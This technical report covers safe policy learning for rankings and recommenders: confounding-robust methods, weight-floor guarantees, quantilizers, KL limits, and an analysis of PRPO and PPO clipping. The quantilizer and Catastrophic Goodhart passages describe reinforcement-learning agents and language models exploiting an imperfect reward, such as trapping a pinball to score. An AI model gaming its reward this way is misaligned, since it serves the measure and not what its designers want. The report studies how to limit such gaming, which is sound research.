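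One method uses the chance variation in users' clicks instead of randomness in the ranking. It estimates the value of what follows a click, such as a purchase, by weighting each purchase by the item's click probability under the new policy divided by its click probability under the old one. If users click an item 20% of the time under the old policy and would click it 48% of the time under the new one, each purchase counts 2.4 times. This requires that a purchase after a click depends only on the item. It also requires click probabilities for rankings that no user has seen, so the method still needs a model of users.

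Leaving a ranking out of the estimate is harmless for safety if outcomes are never negative, because a lower bound that counts it as zero is still a lower bound. Safe OPG, the method that Kiyohara and colleagues (2025) tested on films, treats new items in this way. It trains on half of the log and checks the lower bound on the other half. Recommending new films lowers this bound even if users would love them, which is why Safe OPG hardly ever did so. (The proof needs the second half to be independent of the policy, but Safe OPG also uses it to adjust how cautious the training is, so the guarantee is not exact.)

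Mixing the old policy with new recommendations is simpler, and proving its guarantee requires no log. If a recommender follows the old policy 95% of the time and recommends new items the other 5%, it keeps at least 95% of the old policy's value however users react, provided that outcomes are never negative and one recommendation does not affect the outcome of another.

Kiyohara and colleagues compared this mixture with a staged version of Safe OPG on a dataset of documents and labels. The staged version requires only the average over all releases to stay above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95 times the old policy's value and the first release achieves 1.05 times, the second may fall to 0.85. When the logging policy was poor, the staged version chose new items 10.8% of the time over five releases and averaged 1.03 times the old policy's value, while the mixture chose new items 5% of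 the time and averaged 0.99 times. With a nearly optimal logging policy, the staged version chose new items only 2.4% of the time and missed the threshold in 2 of 30 runs, whereas the mixture never missed it.

Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, works out how much the log leaves unknown, for a program that chooses which software tool to use. If outcomes lie between l and u, the difference in utility between a new policy π and a baseline π_b is uncertain by

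(u − l) · E[ Σ_a |π(a) − π_b(a)| ]

where the sum runs over the actions that the logging policy never took. A policy that moves 5% of its recommendations to films with no history therefore has a range of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with an infinite log. Actions that both policies take equally often cancel out. So if the log came from some third policy, it can reveal which of the two is better without revealing how good either is.

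Li's method uses the new policy's choice where the log covers both policies' choices, and the baseline's choice everywhere else. In five runs with gaps in the log, this reduced the structural uncertainty from 0.13 to zero. Random error remained, and the lower bound on the improvement was not above zero in any of 15 runs.

### When the log hides why the system chose a ranking

A log can contain many different rankings even if they were not chosen at random. Suppose a search engine puts travel guides first for people who have recently looked at flights, but the log does not record their browsing. Guides in first place then earn many clicks, and a new policy learned from the log may put them first for everyone. The unrecorded browsing is a hidden confounder because it affected both the choice of ranking and the outcome. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen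 and London, 2023) describes how an unknown past recommendation policy can also be a hidden confounder and even reverse the result of a comparison.

Observational data suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but researchers stopped a randomised trial of the therapy early because it was increasing the disease. Kallus and Zhou (2018) use this case in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* to motivate a method that assumes a limit on the strength of hidden confounding and plans for the worst case within that limit.

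Let ẽ be the probability of the chosen action given what the log records, and e the true probability, which may also depend on hidden facts. Kallus and Zhou assume

1/Γ ≤ [ e / (1 − e) ] / [ ẽ / (1 − ẽ) ] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and larger values allow more of it, without limit at Γ = ∞. For an action with ẽ = 0.5, Γ = 2 allows true probabilities from one third to two thirds. For each candidate policy, the method computes the worst result relative to the baseline over all weights that Γ allows, then picks the policy whose worst result is best. The baseline is again a candidate, so the method keeps it unless another policy does better even in the worst case.

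Suppose a website's staff want to keep their old banner unless a new one is better. They chose which banner to show for reasons they did not record, and showed each about half the time. Visitors clicked the old banner 20% of the time and the new one 40%. The table gives the click rates that the method allows for each banner if it were shown to everyone.

| Γ | Old banner | New banner | Decision |
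|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | Switch |
| 1.5 | 14% to 27% | 31% to 50% | Switch |
| 2 | 11% to 33% | 25% to 57% | Keep the old banner |

At Γ = 2, the new banner's worst-case click rate is 25% and the old banner's is 11%, so choosing the banner with the best worst-case rate would mean switching. But the old banner's true rate could be 33%, so switching could lower the click rate. The right criterion for deployment safety is the worst-case gain over the baseline, which here is the old banner. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that the two criteria select the same policy when there is no hidden confounding.

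Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline except for an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The proof assumes that outcomes are bounded, every action has a minimum true probability, the policies are limited in complexity, and the baseline is one of the candidates. It also assumes that Γ, the limit on how much hidden variables can change the action probabilities, is large enough, which no amount of data can confirm. One way to choose Γ is to leave out a recorded variable, such as age, measure how much the probabilities change, and ask whether a hidden variable could plausibly change them more.

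*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) narrows the worst-case ranges to only what the assumption allows, which makes the method less likely to keep the baseline unnecessarily. For search results, treating each whole ranking as a separate action would avoid the need for a click model, but with 30,240 actions, there would again be very few records for each.

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) studied rules that involve no randomness, so the log shows people's outcomes only under the action the rule gave them. Without further assumptions, the only policy the method can justify is the existing one. To justify a different policy, they assume, for example, that outcomes change only gradually between similar people.

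In a constructed example, the existing rule treats everyone with a score of 10 or more, though treatment would help everybody a little. If the success rate is assumed to change by at most about 0.9 percentage points per point of score, the safe rule extends treatment down to a score of 4. This improves results by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for treating everyone. For search results, one could assume that an item's click rate changes by no more than a certain amount from one position to the next. That is weaker than a click model but is still an assumption about users.

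Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from 1,891 cases to apply the method to a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. They found that the system could safely classify more people as low-risk when they gave little weight to new violent crimes, but the method kept the existing score when they gave those crimes a lot of weight. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the system's recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

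## How can a limit on change protect against every possible user?

Mixing a small share of new recommendations into an old policy gives a safety guarantee without a log or a click model, because the mixture limits how much the policy changes. The same reasoning applies to rankings if the company limits how much metric weight each item can lose.

This report derives the theorem, its converse and the additive version below from the utility formula. The closest published equivalent is a theorem about quantilizers, which are systems that choose single actions.

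### A floor under every item's weight

Let w₀(d) be an item's metric weight under the logging policy and w(d) its weight under the new one. Suppose that every item keeps at least a fraction 1 − h of its old weight:

w(d) ≥ (1 − h) · w₀(d) for every item d

Relevance is never negative, so multiplying both sides by R(d) preserves the inequality. Adding up over the items gives

U(π) = Σ_d w(d) · R(d) ≥ (1 − h) · Σ_d w₀(d) · R(d) = (1 − h) · U(π₀)

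With h = 5%, the new policy keeps at least 95% of the old policy's utility on each query, and therefore on average over queries.

The proof doesn't use clicks, examination probabilities or estimated relevances. It also has no δ, because nothing in it is random. Clicks can still influence which of the permitted policies the company chooses. A seller who clicks on their own product may therefore cause a bad choice, but the loss cannot exceed h. (The proof does take for granted that the weights describe what matters and that relevance doesn't change with the ranking.)

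The floor is also necessary. Suppose a company wants to guarantee U(π) ≥ (1 − h) · U(π₀) for every possible set of relevances. One possible population wants only item A, so R(A) = 1 and every other relevance is zero. The old utility is then w₀(A) and the new utility is w(A), so the guarantee requires w(A) ≥ (1 − h) · w₀(A). The same argument applies to every other item and every query, including rare ones, so any method that gives this guarantee must keep every item at or above the floor.

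At h = 0, no item may lose any weight. The DCG weights of a five-result page add up to 2.95 in any order, so if no item loses weight, none can gain any, and the new weights must equal the old ones. A company that promises never to make results worse for any possible user therefore can't make any change that alters these weights, even if a billion logged clicks support it.

The company can make some changes without affecting the measure. If the measure counts only the top five results, the company can reorder everything below them. It can also change how a random policy mixes its rankings, as long as each item's average weight stays the same. For example, with three results, showing all six orders equally often gives the same average weights as showing only ABC, BCA and CAB equally often.

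### The worst loss in points

A company may prefer to limit the loss in points of utility instead of as a percentage. The loss is Σ_d [ w₀(d) − w(d) ] · R(d), and relevance is at most 1. The worst case is that every item that lost weight is fully relevant and every item that gained weight is irrelevant, so

U(π₀) − U(π) ≤ Σ_d max( 0, w₀(d) − w(d) )

The worst loss is the sum of all the weight reductions. The table gives both kinds of worst case for changes to a single page under DCG. The last row is for a measure that gives no weight to anything below fifth place.

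| Change | Worst loss as a share of old utility | Worst loss in DCG points |
|---|---|---|
| Swap ranks 1 and 2 | 37% | 0.37 |
| Swap ranks 2 and 3 | 21% | 0.13 |
| Swap ranks 3 and 4 | 14% | 0.07 |
| Swap ranks 4 and 5 | 10% | 0.04 |
| Move rank 5 to the top and the rest down one | 37% | 0.61 |
| Replace the fifth result with a new one | 100% | 0.39 |

The percentage depends only on the item that loses the largest share of its weight. By this standard, moving the fifth result to the top is therefore no worse than swapping the first two, although it demotes four items and could lower the score by more points. Replacing the fifth result could wipe out the entire score, because it may have been the only relevant result on the page.

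A limit on the percentage loss has to hold for each query, since all the relevance might belong to one of them. A limit in points applies to the average over queries, so a company can use up its margin on a few of them. For example, swapping the top two results for 10% of searches lowers the average by at most 0.037 points. But a fixed number of points is a large share of utility when few results are relevant. A margin of 0.15 points is about 5% of the highest possible DCG for a five-result page, and half the utility of a ranker that scores 0.3.

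### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor worked out a similar guarantee for agents that choose one action at a time. The agent has an imperfect estimate of each action's value and a trusted source of ordinary actions, such as those a person would take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Taylor's work in *New paper* (2015), which describes the agent, called a quantilizer. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the trusted source's actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top 10%, weighting each action by how often the source takes it.

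This makes no action more than ten times as likely as before. In general, if D(a) is the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) is the q-quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ_a Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a D(a) · c(a)

If ordinary behaviour causes a certain accident once in 1,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it at most once in 100, even if nobody thought to include it in the estimate of value. The quantilizer also has the highest estimated value of any strategy that guarantees this limit for every possible accident. Such a strategy can't make any action more than ten times as likely, so it does best by raising the actions with the highest estimated value to ten times their old probability until the probabilities add up to one.

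*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves the converse with an argument similar to the one above for rankings. If all the hidden cost falls on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor, the expected cost rises by exactly that factor. If the new strategy takes an action that the trusted source never took, the expected cost has no limit.

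Rankings need a floor because utility is a benefit, and the ceiling that quantilizers use to limit harm doesn't provide one. A 0.5-quantilizer at most doubles the probability of any action, but it never takes the half of the trusted actions that it rates lowest, so anyone who benefited only from those actions loses all of that benefit.

Carey also considers a hidden value that can be arbitrarily good or bad. A new strategy might take an enormously valuable action less often or an enormously harmful one more often, so only an exact copy of the trusted behaviour has any guarantee. The case h = 0 resembles this result, but relevance lies between 0 and 1, so a small change to a ranking can do only limited harm.

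Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to discourage. In all three tasks, an agent trained only on the stated reward exploited it and did badly by the designer's standard, and the quantilizers did better. However, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation of the human players on two tasks, including pinball. On the third, which involved a hopping robot, a 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation.

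The theorem applied to only one of the three tasks, Pinball, so these results don't demonstrate the guarantee. The trained networks also only approximated quantilizers, and the proof doesn't cover approximations. The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If the agent applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each of ten decisions separately, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely, and a cost that depends on the whole sequence could rise by the same factor. MIRI lists such repeated settings among the quantilizer's weaknesses.

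### Why limiting the average change is weaker

Many methods limit the average change in a policy instead of the change to each item or action. The most common measure is the KL divergence that appears in the PAC-Bayesian bounds,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_a π(a) · ln[ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the probability ratio, averaged over the actions the new policy takes. If no action becomes more than β times as likely, the KL divergence is therefore at most ln β. A limit on the KL divergence doesn't limit every ratio, because one ratio can be very large if the new policy takes that action rarely enough.

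If a recommender picks one of 100 films at random, dropping one film gives a KL divergence of only 0.010, but people who wanted that film lose all the value they were getting. Another policy keeps every film at 95% or more of its old probability and gives the freed 5% to one favourite. Its KL divergence is 0.058, nearly six times as large, although nobody can lose more than 5% of the value they were getting. A KL limit of 0.03 would permit the first policy and forbid the second.

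He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use limits of both kinds to stop a language model from reproducing copyrighted books. Their method keeps the model's output close to that of a second model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The user chooses a budget K for how far the two may differ. The main version limits the KL divergence, and they prove a corresponding guarantee for the logarithm of the largest ratio.

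The same budget can allow very different rates of copying in the two versions. Suppose the openly licensed model would write a certain passage once in a billion attempts, and K = 1. The ratio limit allows the combined model to write the passage at most 2.7 times in a billion attempts, while the KL limit allows it in up to about 6% of attempts. The 6% is a mathematical maximum, not a measured rate. In the experiments, the method removed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the unrestricted model and the openly licensed one.

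The protection from a KL limit depends on how bad the rare outcomes can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied language models trained to score highly on an imperfect measure of quality, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. They proved that if the scores have a heavy tail (extreme values are not very rare), a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by making extreme outcomes slightly more common. Such a policy may be no more useful than the original model, because the extreme scores can come entirely from errors in the measure.

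With light tails, a small KL divergence means a small change in the average. Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score text, and the results mostly pointed to light tails. For one model, they searched for text with an unusually high score. A policy that 1% of the time produced the highest-scoring text they found would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model, but would have raised the average score by only 0.026.

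Relevance cannot exceed 1, so this kind of runaway can't happen with rankings. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to √(KL/2), which is 0.07 for the policy that drops a film. A KL limit therefore restricts how far the average can fall in absolute terms, but doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps a given share of what they had.

Averaging over queries hides large changes in the same way. In the click-model method, a query that makes up one search in 1,000 can have a divergence D of 11 yet raise the average only from 1 to 1.01.

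### Is such a guarantee merely conservative?

The floor is very restrictive when h is small. On a page with a fixed order of five results, any h below 10% rules out every change, because even the fourth result would lose 10% of its weight by moving down one place. The worst cases may also be far from what happens in practice. In the 2023 simulations by Gupta and colleagues, relevance ranged only from 0.20 to 0.30. Swapping the first two results there could have lowered DCG by at most about 5%, whereas a guarantee for every possible user has to allow for a 37% loss.

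The usual reply is that the company chooses the permitted loss. It can accept a larger loss for film searches than for medical ones, and randomizing the order lets it use the limit more efficiently. Take items A and B from the earlier examples (relevances 0.4 and 0.8, A in first place) and a permitted loss of h = 5%. The company may show B first in 13.5% of searches, since A then keeps 95% of its weight on average. This raises utility by about 2%, compared with 16% for putting B first every time.

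That reply is correct, but a limit on losses also limits gains. With a floor of 1 − h and a fixed total weight W, only a share h of the weight is free to move. At best, all of it goes to the most relevant item, so

U(π) − U(π₀) ≤ h · [ W · R_max − U(π₀) ]

where R_max is the highest relevance of any item. In the example with A and B, the limit on the gain is 0.40 · h, or 0.02 points at h = 5%, which is exactly what the random mixture achieves. Gupta and colleagues (2024) likewise acknowledge that PRPO, which clips the reward for changing an item's weight, prevents increases in performance as well as decreases.

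A limit on change therefore suits a ranker that is already good and has little left to gain, but it blocks most of the possible improvement to a poor one. If the best item is four times as relevant as the weighted average of what the page displays, the formula limits the gain to 3h. With h = 5%, the gain is at most 15%, even though a much better ranking might have doubled utility.

The company can also reach a better policy by making the change in stages. *Incremental Fairness in Two-Sided Market Platforms* (2019) proposes this for recommenders, so that sellers don't suddenly lose their exposure, and sets a minimum utility for customers at each intermediate step. With a 5% limit per release, putting B permanently above A would take nine releases. By then the worst possible loss relative to the original ranking is the full 37%, so in the worst case the final change is no safer than making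 it all at once. But the company can measure the effect of each release and stop if results get worse.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user state an acceptable level of harm and uses data to find how much change this allows. The method starts from a safe policy and an untested, optimised one, and limits how much more likely any action can become than it is under the safe policy. It tries limits from strict to loose on data from the safe policy, weighting each observation by the probability ratio. It picks the loosest limit at which the estimated harm, with a margin for error, is acceptable, provided the same is true of every stricter limit tried.

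If the safe policy causes harm in 1% of cases and the user accepts 5%, a limit of five on every ratio is enough whatever the world is like. The data may show that a much looser limit is also acceptable, for example because the actions that become more common are harmless. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits improved performance because the system wasted fewer tests on designs that could not work.

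This extra freedom depends on evidence. The guarantee of Prinster and colleagues covers expected harm. It requires that the environment stays the same, that harm is recorded and bounded, and that the calibration is stable when a single observation changes. It doesn't need a model of users, but applying it to whole rankings would again leave very few matching records. Estimating harm from individual clicks would avoid that problem but would again require a click model.

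## How does PRPO work, and what has been shown about it?

Proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO) trains a ranking policy on clicks, but gives no extra reward for changing an item's metric weight by more than a set factor. Gupta and colleagues presented it in 2024 as the first unconditionally safe method for learning to rank. In their simulations, it limited the damage from deliberately misleading clicks, while their click-model method did not. Their theorem proves much less than unconditional safety, because its proof covers only the setting that leaves the old ranking in place. A guarantee for every possible user also requires a minimum weight for every item, which PRPO doesn't impose.

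### Proximal policy optimisation

The idea behind PRPO comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In each round, PPO collects data with the current policy and uses them for several updates. The data provide little information about policies that act very differently, so PPO discourages large changes within a round.

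For each action in the data, let x be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the average action. PPO maximises the average of

min( x · A, clip(x, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" replaces any x outside the range with the nearest end of it. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, give 0.2 as a typical ε. Suppose the old policy took an action 20% of the time. If the action did better than average, the learner earns more by raising its probability to 24%, and nothing more beyond that. If it did worse than average, the reward for making it rarer stops at 16%.

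Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the objective fastest. Colletti and Holzinger show that an action stops contributing to the gradient only when its ratio has left the range in the direction that the advantage favours, meaning that a good action has become too common or a bad one too rare. If a good action has become too rare or a bad one too common, the gradient still moves the ratio back towards the range. They also prove that clipping has the same gradient as a penalty on KL divergence whose strength varies from action to action. The penalty is zero until the ratio leaves the range in the favoured direction, and from there it exactly cancels the reward for going further. It never exceeds that reward, so it doesn't move the policy back into the range.

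### From actions to items

PPO doesn't suit whole rankings, because the ratio of a ranking's new probability to its old one becomes very large. PRPO therefore clips the ratio of an item's new metric weight to its old one instead.

Write R̃(d) for the doubly robust estimate of an item's relevance. Let r(d) = w₀(d) · R̃(d), where w₀(d) is the item's weight under the logging policy. The estimated utility of a new policy for one query is then

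Σ_d [ w(d) / w₀(d) ] · r(d)

This is the ordinary doubly robust estimate in another form, since the old weights cancel. PRPO replaces each term with f(w(d)/w₀(d), r(d)), where

f(x, r) = min(x, e+) · r if r ≥ 0

f(x, r) = max(x, e−) · r if r < 0

Raising the weight of an item with a positive estimate increases PRPO's objective only until the weight reaches e+ times its old value. An item with a negative estimate always lowers the objective, but by less as its weight falls, until the weight reaches e− times its old value. Gupta and colleagues give an example with DCG weights and e+ = 1.15, in which moving a positive item up from sixth place brings no further increase beyond fourth place, and moving one up from fourth brings none beyond third.

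Negative estimates are common in short logs, even though true relevance is never negative. With the trust-bias values from Oosterhuis's simulation, an item that is always ranked first has an estimated relevance of −0.65/0.35, or −1.86, after one search without a click.

The gradient of the objective, which Gupta prints in full in the thesis, is

Σ_d [ gradient of w(d)/w₀(d) ] · r(d) · I(d)

where I(d) is 1 if r(d) is positive and the ratio is at most e+, or if r(d) is negative and the ratio is at least e−. Otherwise it is 0. An engineer can therefore add PRPO to any ranking method that trains by following a gradient, by switching off some items' contributions.

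PRPO also works with other estimates of relevance. *Proximal Ranking Policy Optimization for Practical Safety in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024), a short version of the work, applies it to IPS, where r(d) is the item's weighted clicks times its old weight. These values are never negative, so the lower limit e− has no effect. The only active limit is the upper one, beyond which raising an item's weight no longer improves the objective.

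### The theorem and its proof

The safety theorem concerns one query and one old ranking, and assumes that r(d) is nonzero for every item. It states that for every margin Δ ≥ 0, there are values of e− and e+ for which the ranking that maximises the PRPO objective differs in utility from the old ranking by at most Δ.

The proof sets e− = e+ = 1:

1. In the old ranking every ratio is 1, so each item contributes r(d).
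2. An item with a positive estimate contributes min(x, 1) · r(d). This is never more than r(d), and it is less if the item loses weight.
3. An item with a negative estimate contributes max(x, 1) · r(d). This is also never more than r(d), and it is less if the item gains weight.
4. No ranking therefore scores higher than the old one. If the old ranking is the best, the difference in utility is zero, which is within any margin.

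The proof doesn't use clicks or relevance, so it holds whatever users do. But its last step has a gap. Gupta and colleagues write that any change to the ranking can only lower the objective, which is true if all the estimates have the same sign but can fail if the signs differ. For example, if A is in first place with a negative estimate and B is in second with a positive one, swapping them reduces A's weight and increases B's. Step 2 penalises B only for losing weight, and step 3 penalises A only for gaining it, so the new order scores the same as the old. Both rankings maximise the objective, and if the estimates are wrong, the new one's utility can be 37% lower than the old one's.

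No other choice of e− and e+ closes the gap, because for any values, raising an item with a positive estimate and lowering one with a negative estimate never reduces the objective. The theorem needs an extra rule that keeps the old ranking when another ranking ties with it.

Ties also explain why the theorem excludes estimates of zero. An item with r(d) = 0 contributes nothing to the objective at any rank, so the objective doesn't penalize moving it. With IPS, every item that nobody has clicked has an estimate of zero. If users have clicked only the fifth result on a page, the first four can appear in any order without changing the score, even with both limits set to 1. The tie rule would handle this case too.

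For other ranges, Gupta and colleagues write that they "bound the difference in utility to a lesser degree", but they give no formula. The theorem shows that some setting meets a 5% margin, but the only setting it identifies is the one that leaves the logging policy unchanged. The click-model method also has such a setting. For a given log, its penalty grows without limit as δ approaches zero, and the best policy then has the same weights as the logging policy. PRPO differs because a fixed clipping range does not change as the log grows, while the click-model penalty shrinks whether or not the click model is right.

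### What clipping allows at the optimum

For ranges other than 1, the size of the possible loss has to be worked out. Take A in first place and B in second, both with positive estimates, DCG weights of 1 and 0.63, and e+ = 1.15. If the learner must choose a fixed order, keeping A first scores

R̃(A) + 0.63 · R̃(B)

Putting B first multiplies its weight by 1.58, but PRPO counts only 1.15 of this, so the new order scores

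0.63 · R̃(A) + 1.15 × 0.63 · R̃(B)

The second is larger if B's estimate is more than 3.9 times A's. With the usual relevances of 0.4 and 0.8, PRPO keeps A first, although B would rank first without clipping. With estimates of 0.1 and 0.4, PRPO swaps them, and A loses 37% of its weight. If A was actually the only relevant result, the page loses 37% of its utility. Clipping raises the evidence needed for the swap but doesn't make the swap less harmful.

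Such evidence can come from very little data. With IPS, if the user clicks B but not A in a single search, A gets an estimate of zero, and any e+ above 1 then leads to a swap.

A policy that may randomise behaves better here. It can show B first in only some searches, and B's average weight reaches the ceiling when that share is 26%. Showing B first more often would add nothing to B's contribution and would reduce A's, so the learner stops there. The table compares the two kinds of policy, assuming that B's estimate is higher.

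| e+ | Fixed order: B goes first if its estimate exceeds A's by a factor of | Weight A then loses | Random order: searches with B first | Weight A loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11.7 | 37% | 9% | 3% |
| 1.15 | 3.9 | 37% | 26% | 9% |
| 1.30 | 1.95 | 37% | 51% | 19% |
| 1.58 or more | 1 | 37% | 100% | 37% |

In the random case with two items, the limit on B's gain also limits A's loss, because B can gain only at A's expense. On a longer page, several items can gain at the expense of one. Suppose a page has five results and the top one has the lowest estimate, though still a positive one. The other four have old weights that add up to 1.95, and the objective improves if each grows by 15% at the top item's expense. The top item then loses 0.29 of its weight of 1, or 29%. The lower limit doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to items with negative estimates. An engineer who set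 the range from 1/1.15 to 1.15 might have expected a loss of at most 13%. On a page of ten results, the same range lets the top item lose 53%.

These figures do suggest a formula of the kind the theorem lacks. If every estimate is positive and the learner can mix rankings freely, the best policy keeps every item at or below its ceiling, because weight above the ceiling would earn more elsewhere on the page. All the gains together, and so all the losses, are then at most e+ − 1 times the total weight W:

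U(π₀) − U(π) ≤ (e+ − 1) · W

For a page of five under DCG and e+ = 1.15, this comes to 0.44 points. It holds for any true relevances.

PRPO's formula fails when estimates are negative. Suppose item A has a negative estimate, item B has a positive one, and the range is 1/1.15 to 1.15. The objective rises until B comes first in 35% of searches, when both items have passed their limits. It is flat from there to 100%, so always putting B first scores the same as putting it first in 35% of searches.

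### Does clipping keep trained policies close to the old one?

The calculations so far concern the best possible policy. Real training changes a neural network's parameters in many small steps, and a step that raises one item's score usually changes other items' scores too. An item past its limit no longer contributes to the gradient, so steps based on other items can move it further past the limit.

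Researchers have seen this happen in PPO. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO often fails to keep ratios within bounds, and cites earlier work in which ratios reached 40. It attributes this to the missing gradients, which leave nothing to bring the policy back. For language-model training, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes PPO as "fundamentally unable to enforce a strict trust region", meaning a firm limit on how far the new policy can move from the old one.

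Xie and colleagues propose a penalty that does pull back. For each action it maximises

x · A − ( |A| / 2ε ) · (x − 1)²

With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the gradient with respect to x is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0 at 1.2 and −1 at 1.4, where clipping would give 0.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) compared clipping with a quadratic penalty on language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained to solve mathematics problems. The experiments varied how many times training reused each batch of the model's answers. With clipping, training became unstable at about eight passes over each batch and collapsed by sixteen in most configurations, while more and more of the ratios fell outside the clipping range. With the quadratic penalty, training stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy. Reuse matters for PRPO because it trains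 on a single log throughout, though a ranker with one weight per item is much simpler than a language model.

There is also evidence that clipping helps. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) found in experiments that PPO's clipping restrained the policy and helped it learn, even though it couldn't strictly keep ratios within the range. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) compared PPO with TRPO, an older method that limits the average KL divergence. The smallest ratios were often higher under PPO, which means that the largest proportional drops in an action's probability were often smaller than under TRPO. This matters for rankings, where the danger comes from items that lose weight.

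PPO stays close to the old policy partly for reasons other than clipping. Colletti and Holzinger cite work showing that other details of common PPO implementations, rather than clipping, keep the new policy close to the old one. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) replaced clipping with stopping each round of training early, and their method clearly outperformed PPO on many simulated control tasks. A mathematical analysis of PPO, *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), also relies on a separate KL limit to keep most ratios close to one.

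A ratio can stay inside the range even when the change is large. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a word whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, which a range of 0.8 to 1.2 permits. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 hardly changes what the model writes, but its ratio is 100, far outside the range. Rankings have the same asymmetry. With DCG weights and a range of 0.5 to 2, an item can fall from first place to third and stay within the range, but bringing a rarely displayed item onto the page quickly exceeds it.

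*Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that PPO constrains only the actions in the data, so the others can drift. This is less of a problem for PRPO, which computes a weight for every item that the logging policy displayed, clicked or not. In the IPS version, however, items without clicks have r(d) = 0 and can drift in the same way.

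The PRPO experiments reported the quality of the trained rankings but not how far the weights moved, so it is unknown whether the trained rankers stayed within their ranges.

How well training finds the optimum also depends on the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues trained their rankers with REINFORCE, a basic method that estimates the gradient from sampled rankings, and suggested PL-Rank as a faster alternative well suited to PRPO. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, that PL-Rank is unstable over long training. Its performance began to fall sharply within 250 passes through the data, on the training queries as well as the test queries, which rules out overfitting. They trace the problem to rounding errors, probably made worse by using 32-bit numbers where earlier work had used 64-bit ones. Their replacement estimates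 each item's average weight under the policy and lets standard software compute the gradient of any differentiable function of those weights. PRPO's objective is such a function except at the clipping limits, but they didn't test their method on PRPO.

### Simulations with the right click model

Gupta and colleagues tested PRPO on the Yahoo, MSLR and Istella datasets, with five results per page. They turned the expert labels into relevances of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and generated clicks using the trust-bias model with Oosterhuis's parameters. The logs held between 100 and a billion searches. They measured NDCG@5 on test queries and averaged the scores over ten runs.

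The methods had to estimate the logging policy's weights from the log. Training stopped when performance on a separate set of simulated clicks no longer improved.

Gupta and colleagues widened the clipping range as the search log grew, which they call adaptive clipping. For a log of N searches, they set e− = c(N) and e+ = 1/c(N), where c(N) falls towards zero as N grows. The table shows the resulting ranges for the four versions of c(N) they tried, assuming the logarithm is natural.

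| c(N) | 100 searches | 10,000 searches | 1 million searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1/log N | 0.22 to 4.6 | 0.11 to 9.2 | 0.07 to 13.8 |
| 100/N | 1 to 1 | 0.01 to 100 | 0.0001 to 10,000 |
| 0.01/N | 0.0001 to 10,000 | 0.000001 to 1 million | 0.00000001 to 100 million |

The main comparison used the 100/N setting. PRPO reached the logging policy's score within about 500 searches on all three datasets, as did the safe doubly robust method, whose guarantee is based on the trust-bias model. The plain doubly robust estimator stayed far below that score with fewer than 100,000 searches. Gupta and colleagues think its relevance predictions were poor when clicks were scarce. With large logs, all three methods came close to a ranker trained on the true labels, but plain IPS had still not done so after a billion searches.

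The other versions behaved as expected from their ranges. PRPO was less safe at the start with 0.01/N, stayed closer to the logging policy throughout with 1/log N, and hardly departed from it with c = 1. Changing c had a larger effect than changing δ in the safe doubly robust method. Gupta and colleagues consider this an advantage of PRPO because it gives engineers more control.

PRPO avoided most of the doubly robust estimator's early losses without giving up its later gains. But these results provide little evidence about the effect of limiting change, because the range set by 100/N stops restricting much of the page very early. In this simulation, the metric weights are the chances of a click on a fully relevant item, which run from 1.00 in first place to 0.60 in fifth. The weight of an item that was always on the page can therefore rise by at most a factor of 1.67, and the range's upper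 limit passes that value at 167 searches. By 500 searches, when PRPO matched the logging policy, the range was 0.2 to 5. The upper limit could then affect only items that the old ranker had seldom displayed or whose weight the log underestimated.

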